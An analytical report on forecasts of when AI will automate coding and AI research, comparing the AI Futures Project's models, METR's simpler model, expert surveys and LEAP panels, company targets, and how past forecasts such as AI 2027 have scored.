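X is the rate of experiments, K is the compute for them, W is coding labour and a is the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements, so a fixed supply of compute limits X however much labour is added. The forecasters are very unsure how high that limit is, and their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x.

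In the model, the value of an experiment is proportional to the researcher's taste, which is 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for the best in a thousand. The best in a thousand is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. When AI reaches the median, it replaces half the staff but raises the company's average taste by only 12%, because the people it replaces were contributing the least. When it matches the best in a thousand, the average is 3.4 times the all-human level.

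The last step turns research into better algorithms:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is algorithmic efficiency, T is the company's average taste, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and choosing experiments, and the calculation repeats.

METR counts 33 parameters in the model. Data determine only some of them, so each forecaster supplies a range of plausible values. The program draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. If half the runs reach an AC by 2030, the median forecast is 2030.

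In December 2025, Lifland's median run reached an AC in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median from his own runs, late 2029, and widened the range on both sides.

After AI has automated all AI research, better research taste alone may make each doubling of its research speedup take less time than the last. This happened in 38% of Lifland's runs. In his median run, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, so continued acceleration would depend on more compute.

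### Five years later than the old model

The group had used a simpler model for its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It forecast a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the AC. With Lifland's median values and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

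| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes a limit | 1 year |
| New parameter values | 1 year |

The two-year change corrected errors in the old model. In that model, AI that made research twice as fast kept algorithms improving twice as fast forever, as if good ideas never got harder to find. A bug had also made the speedup from half-capable AI too large. Only part of the last row, about seven months, came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. Nearly all of the revision came from rethinking the model rather than from new evidence, which is a reason for caution about trusting any single version of it.

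### The trouble with time horizons

Forecasters disagree about the time horizon an AC requires. Kokotajlo first set it at three years at 80% reliability, and Lifland set it at about 130 years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both also shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

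The gap between one year and 130 years is seven doublings. How much time that represents depends on whether each doubling gets easier. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026, assumes that the first doubling takes four months, and leaves out the model's other feedbacks:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | AC needs a one-year horizon | AC needs a 130-year horizon |
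|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | May 2028 | December 2028 |
| Equally long | October 2029 | February 2032 |
| 10% longer | April 2032 | April 2041 |

The disagreement about the requirement moves the forecast date by seven months if doublings speed up and by nine years if they slow down. METR singled out this change in doubling speed in February 2026, when it found that varying that parameter alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's own test in December, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034, although with a four-month doubling time the date was 2030.

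A physicist who read the AI Futures Project's blog disputed the idea behind the faster curve, that the horizon must eventually become infinite. The physicist argued that a programmer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially. The group accepted this view as reasonable and said that users could represent it in the model by choosing exponential growth and a lower requirement.

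That reply is fair, but it means forecasters have to choose the two settings together. If they switch to exponential growth but keep a 130-year requirement, they get a late date that neither side would defend.

Another reader noted that METR tests models with fairly basic tools. An AI that can build tools to split up a large job and check the pieces might become an AC at a shorter measured horizon. The group agreed that this was a valid reason to lower the requirement somewhat, but had left it out because they didn't think the effect was large enough.

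### METR's simpler model

METR's Thomas Kwa responded to the horizon problem in February 2026 by building a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It works with f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln H])

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of human researchers. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the logistic (S-shaped) function. The speed of automation is v. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for AI to go from doing 50% of tasks to 73%. In the second equation, α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research.

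As in Davidson's model, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so at 99% automation the same staff complete 100 times as much work.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints, f starts at 37.5% and 1/v is 2.85. For f to reach 99%, its log-odds have to rise from −0.51 to 4.60, an increase of 5.1. The logarithm of effective compute therefore has to rise by 5.1 × 2.85 ≈ 14.6, which means effective compute has to grow by a factor of about two million. Kwa assumed that compute grows 2.6x a year and efficiency 5x, so effective compute grows 13x a year and would grow that much in 5.7 years, by late 2031.

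The full simulation also includes slower growth in compute and staff after 2029, and faster research as AI takes over more of it. Its median for 99% automation is 2032. Slow automation and a high β, which means that ideas quickly get harder to find, delay the date most. Ignoring any slowdown in compute, the calculation above gives the start of 2029 with 1/v at 1.5, and mid-2034 with 1/v at 4.2. The importance of labour relative to compute has only a modest effect, because both are growing fast.

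METR describes three of the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative: capability never grows faster than its inputs imply, AI never does quite all of the work, and extra output on automated tasks can't make up for too little output on the others. The model still gives a date in the early 2030s, and Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

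That conclusion is stronger than the model supports. Kwa chose the parameter ranges by making educated guesses and asking colleagues. He doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did little research before 2025. The model also treats coding and research taste as one skill. If AI stays poor at choosing research directions, it could learn to do 90% of the tasks on schedule but take much longer to learn the rest.

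### Replacing the horizon with uplift or revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the AC level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer coding uplift because forecasters agree more closely on the level of uplift an AC would reach (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1x means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and 20x for an AC. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19:

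log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

The AC then arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
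| An AC gives 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons. But today's uplift is uncertain, and changing the estimate from 1.2x, near METR's result for its original programmers, to Anthropic's self-reported 4x moves the date by 20 months.

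The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

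If staff always report three times the true value of uplift minus one, the estimated starting point is too high but the doubling time is unaffected. If they exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic, the estimated doubling time is also too short.

In the full model, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the simulation calculates when AI can do all the coding. Uplift doubles faster near the end because the last human tasks slow down the rest of the work, which speeds up each time AI takes over one of them.

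The revenue method relates the leading AI company's yearly revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an AC would earn, then calculates when revenue will reach that level. The forecasters expect revenue to grow 5x to 7x a year. At 6x, it would reach 20 times today's level in 20 months and 200 times in 35 months.

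Revenue is easy to measure, but it also rises when a company gives customers more of its computing power or raises its profit margin. An AC kept for internal use might bring in no revenue directly. The group had earlier tried an even simpler extrapolation. It assumed that the leading companies' revenue of about $20 billion would grow 4.1x a year, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this result some weight as a sign of when AI might do most work of all kinds, but it has little to do with coding.

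Each forecaster weights the three methods and then adjusts the combined result. Lifland and colleagues arrived at these dates for the AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. Kokotajlo saw more support in a comparison with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

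This agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the values for all three methods. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift values. Someone who already expects an AC around 2028 can easily find a time horizon, an uplift and a revenue figure that seem plausible and each imply that date.

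### The November 2026 revision

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the report's 80% share for AI to the 1.9x pace of Anthropic's benchmark scores, and estimate that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a rerun of *AI 2027* reaches 1.7x only around April 2027, which would put reality about five months ahead of the scenario.

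All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development by a substantial amount. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. They used six methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
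| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Use a small model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
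| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method resembles the rest of the AI Futures Model without its feedback. For illustration, suppose AI's research taste matched the median researcher's in September 2026 and improves by three standard deviations a year. It would take about a year to gain the 3.1 standard deviations needed to match the best researcher in a thousand. The group's July date allows for uncertainty in the values differently from its September date.

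The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and staff uplift all leave out further acceleration from AI, and including it would make their dates earlier. They also share much of their evidence. Anthropic supplied the figures on automation and uplift, and the first three methods use METR's report on Anthropic, so an error in that report or in the company's data could make several dates too early at once.

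### What filtering the model does

The first method gives the earliest date. In August, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive values, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. The filter keeps only those runs. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste matched the median researcher's by September 2026, and such a run takes only a few more months to reach a SAR.

Filtering is a sound way to update a model when the model's structure is correct and only its parameter values are uncertain. It goes wrong when something outside the model caused an unexpected result. If Anthropic moved far more compute into experiments than the model projects, for example, filtering would attribute the result to unusually capable AI, and the forecast would extrapolate that capability.

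When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a 1.2x acceleration in May, the SAR came later, because 1.2x and 1.7x together imply slower growth than the surviving runs usually had. The 1.7x measurement alone doesn't show how fast the acceleration is growing.

If METR's estimate is right, it is strong evidence that something in the August model was wrong, because the result had less than a 4% chance under that model. The forecasters considered different parameter values and changes to the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their leading candidates for the error include how the model handles coding when AI is close to the AC level.

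That would fit the model's history. In December 2025, the group lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, which delayed the old model's date by two years. The correction for harder ideas was plainly right, but the new curve may have risen too slowly.

The compute projections are another possible cause. Nobody had updated them since December 2025, and Halstead wrote in August that he had since become more optimistic about spending on AI. He also warned that the projections might miss a burst of progress from pretraining improvements that companies had not yet used.

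### Is 1.7x believable?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the group changed its forecast too quickly. He had earlier calculated that AI would need to make researchers about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.6x, and he now finds that implausible because of what it would imply about Anthropic's choices.

If large teams are inefficient in the way the AI Futures Model assumes, matching a sevenfold speedup takes 49 (7²) times as many people. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. By Greenblatt's formula, it would also rather lose 91% of its compute for experiments. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree with either statement.

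OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. With 60% of the staff, each person has to work about 1.3 times as fast to keep up, since the square root of 1/0.6 is 1.29. The compute answer gives nearly the same figure. That uplift makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

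This question is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them weigh AI against something they value. But the comparison was with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the result leaves out whatever that model had contributed. The survey is also about OpenAI, not Anthropic. Tadepalli himself expects the true acceleration to be somewhat higher than 1.12x. The survey gives reason to doubt 7x, but it doesn't show whether 1.7x is too high.

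He also points out that Google DeepMind has nearly caught up in public models, although its reported automation of research is closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI help already determined which company leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. This is weaker evidence, since DeepMind's position also depends on its compute, and Anthropic may still have much better internal models.

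Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

### How the dates have moved

The table includes the first *AI 2027* forecasts, for which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median.

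| Date made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | 2032 |
| February 2026 | Kwa | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
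| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues | SAR | 2027 |

The rows aren't all comparable. An "intelligence explosion" is a period of rapid self-improvement rather than a level of skill, and a SAR is harder to build than an AC. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters hadn't agreed whether to account for government intervention.

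Even so, Kokotajlo's date for the AC moved more than a year later and then two years earlier within 16 months, if the 2028 date he gave is a fair guide to when he first expected one. All three revisions in 2026 made the date earlier. A forecaster who knew that the next revision would do this should already have changed the date, so either the evidence kept surprising the group or its members were slow to react to it.

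### Data, parameters and structure

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts that AI companies could publish, including the redacted evidence behind METR's 80%. Records of how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments in 2025 and 2026 would show whether Tadepalli's explanation is right. If most of the acceleration came from compute, there would no longer be a basis for the February 2027 date, but the faster trend would still support an earlier SAR than the August forecasts did.

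Forecasters who use the same data and the same program still get different dates if they choose different parameter values. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians were 26 months apart, and their 90% dates were 40 years apart. Part of this difference comes from the adjustments each makes afterwards for mistakes in the model. New data can narrow such a gap only if they bear on the disputed values. Another year of time-horizon measurements would help estimate the current doubling time, but would do little to settle whether an AC needs a horizon of one year or 130 years.

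A model's structure is harder to check, because two models can fit today's data and still diverge later. Suppose AI does 90% of coding tasks instantly. In Kwa's model, people then work 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, a surplus of one kind of code can make up slightly for a shortage of another, so they work (1 − 0.9)^−1.5, or about 32, times as fast. At 25%, the speedups are 1.3x and 1.5x, too close for any existing productivity study to tell apart.

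The forecast for the step from a SAR to a TED-AI also depends on the model's structure. The AI Futures Model estimates general ability from progress in AI research, using a conversion that the group calls very rough. Tadepalli objects that people who expect a long gap usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence about that. Someone could consistently accept the 1.7x, expect a SAR in 2027, and give a TED-AI before 2028 a much lower chance than 35%.

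## Expert surveys, company targets and the record of past forecasts

Forecasting models rely on many inputs that people choose by judgement. Surveys ask experts directly for a date. The target dates of some past forecasts of both kinds have now passed, so we can check how good that judgement has been.

### How the question changes the answer

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, before the first reasoning models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those who received the invitation.

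In the survey, 1,714 people estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. For a second question, 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

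An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69 years between them. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made respondents think harder about practical obstacles. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap among 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, who put an even chance for all tasks about 45 years away and for all occupations 122 years away.

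The form of the answer matters too. Half the respondents named the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave the chance within a fixed number of years. For all tasks, the people who named years put an even chance 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

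| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task typically answered 20 years, while those asked how likely this was within 20 years typically said 30%.

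Survey analysts then have to merge these answers into one date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. If three people give chances of 1%, 5% and 90% for 2040, the average is 32% but the median is 5%. Adamczewski uses the median and combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which gives an even chance by 2073, 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He combines the questions because two separate results let people quote whichever they prefer.

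Answers about whether AI would speed up technological progress also varied with the question. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

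A survey like this can't settle whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2035, because the wording of the question alone changes the answer by much more than seven years.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Surveying the same people each time makes it easier to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responds.

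The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. The panel estimated the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year this would happen. To count as AGI, a commercially available AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

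The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both years are earlier than an ordinary median would be because they leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. For someone who holds all of the median expert's views, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave a 75% conditional chance of AGI by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

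In November 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Definitions explain some of the gap with LEAP's forecast, since LEAP's version has to be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of the panel. The LEAP round also came six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which prompted the project's forecasters to replace their August dates with earlier ones. These differences might explain a few years of the gap, but could hardly explain decades.

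In 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each one as the best match for actual progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute then reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If every panelist were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the others to call it rapid, the report would still give rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute later corrected its report.

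Other groups' dates have mostly moved earlier too. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable. The fact that they all moved in the same direction is weak evidence for any particular date, because they were all reacting to the same new models. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), considers a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030 and does not choose between them.

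### Six years of progress in two

Few surveys ask about AI speeding up its own development, but METR (2025) did so in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

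That condition would be hard to meet. If effective compute grew 12x a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew about 3 million-fold. Achieving the same growth in two years would require about 1,730x a year, and the two years would have to begin by January 2027. Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its capability index corresponds to about 87x a year, if a point on that index equals a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic would fall well short.

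METR also asked how the estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the specialists' to 20.5%, so most of the difference between the groups disappeared. Results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning problems, would have changed few participants' estimates, partly because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. The specialists thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

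The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one person changing their mind can move it noticeably. Some participants also seem to have understood "effective compute" differently. The most useful result is that evidence about month-long research projects would reduce the disagreement between the groups. AI can now do many week-long software tasks, but METR has found it much weaker at open-ended research work, so this evidence doesn't exist yet.

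### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second.

OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a required success rate. If the curve through the shorter tasks continues, OpenAI's success rates, published in November, imply that agents would finish only about 12% to 21% of three-day tasks without help. An intern that needs frequent help can still meet the definition, since it works under human direction. But it is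 far from an Automated Coder, which has to work without human engineers.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) stresses that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI also sells the coding agents whose usefulness it was measuring. A vague goal is easier to meet, and meeting a deadline impresses investors, customers and recruits.

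Companies also have an incentive in the opposite direction, because reporting fast automation of research invites regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Calling for such limits is an unusual way to promote a product, although a company that warns about a powerful technology also tells investors that it is powerful.

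OpenAI's targets are still somewhat informative, because the company knows what its unreleased models can do and can assign staff and computing power to meet a date. A target is partly a plan, which the company can change. After a security incident in the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The March 2028 goal could slip for similar reasons even if the technology is ready, and OpenAI has said it will slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

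### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario contained unusually specific predictions, so its creators could grade them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and by August the group's range was 70% to 90%.

A simple version of such a score is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time it really took

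The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, two months later. It took six months, until October, so the pace was 2/6, or 33% of the predicted one. If a measure is still below its predicted level, the grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain instead. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose only to 74.5%, which is 2.5 points out of 13, or a pace of 19%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

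Stretching the scenario's timeline to match a slower pace gives new dates. The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. Without that allowance, the August range puts the start between March and October 2027.

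With so few quantities, the result depends heavily on how the grader averages them. Suppose six measures of compute are all on the predicted pace and the only measure of uplift is at 20% of it. The average of all seven is 89%, but the average of the two categories is 60%. In February the actual scores were 58% to 66% by category, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category figures, which make their scenario look less accurate.

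The choice of baseline can matter as much. Uplift grew at only about 17% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project members explained to a reader that the scenario started from too high an estimate because it came out before METR's trial found that AI had slowed programmers down. As an illustration, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x, while the revised estimates have it rising from 1.0x to 1.25x. Uplift has then gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 if measured from the original starting point, a pace of 17%, but 0.25 if measured from the revised one, a pace of 83%.

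METR's time horizons grew at 66% of the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the underlying model. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

These grades suggest that the scenario was somewhat too fast, which is still a good result for such detailed predictions. They don't test its most controversial claim, that automated research will greatly speed up AI progress in 2027. A forecaster who expected ordinary exponential growth without that speedup might have scored just as well so far.

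### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A larger test comes from 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
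| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were good on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked.

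People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything before 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so that accuracy can't show which group has the better date. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think full automation is decades away.

Ajeya Cotra came third in that contest but soon underestimated the growth in time horizons. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the longest would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, she considered her forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December.

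Her original forecast extrapolated the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case growth had sped up. METR's updated doubling time, published the same month, would have given about 43 hours. METR's November update found that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks of about a week, or 40 hours, so the faster trend predicted well. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 80 hours at the end of December, and the March revision will have been slightly too high.

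The LEAP panel made a similar mistake. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR had measured a year earlier. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's level, it would reach eight hours in September 2026, and even if it doubled every 6.5 months, it would do so in January 2027.

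The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in an earlier survey round, in late 2025, expected a top score of 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, so the jump is less impressive than the percentage suggests. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

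### Do trends predict better than intuition?

Extrapolating trends clearly works over a year or two for tasks that a computer can grade. Most of the large misses above came from people who disregarded the trend or extended an outdated version of it. Cotra's biological anchors forecast failed partly for the same reason, because it used too low a rate of algorithmic progress. Forecasters still have to judge which years to fit. The forecasts of 43 hours and a little under 20 hours, for example, both extended METR's data.

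Some expert forecasts, however, seem to have been too early rather than too late. The predicted dates for 15 of the 18 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers had moved later by 2022 or 2023.

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. This was original research, so it weakens the claim that the good record covers only routine work. But a computer can't check whether a company has chosen the right experiments for the next six months the way it can check a proof.

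The same survey's forecast for when AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper was 2042, then 19 years away. That date also looks late now, but there is no agreed way to decide when AI has reached this milestone. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration, and resolved forecasts about AI's research ability are especially scarce.

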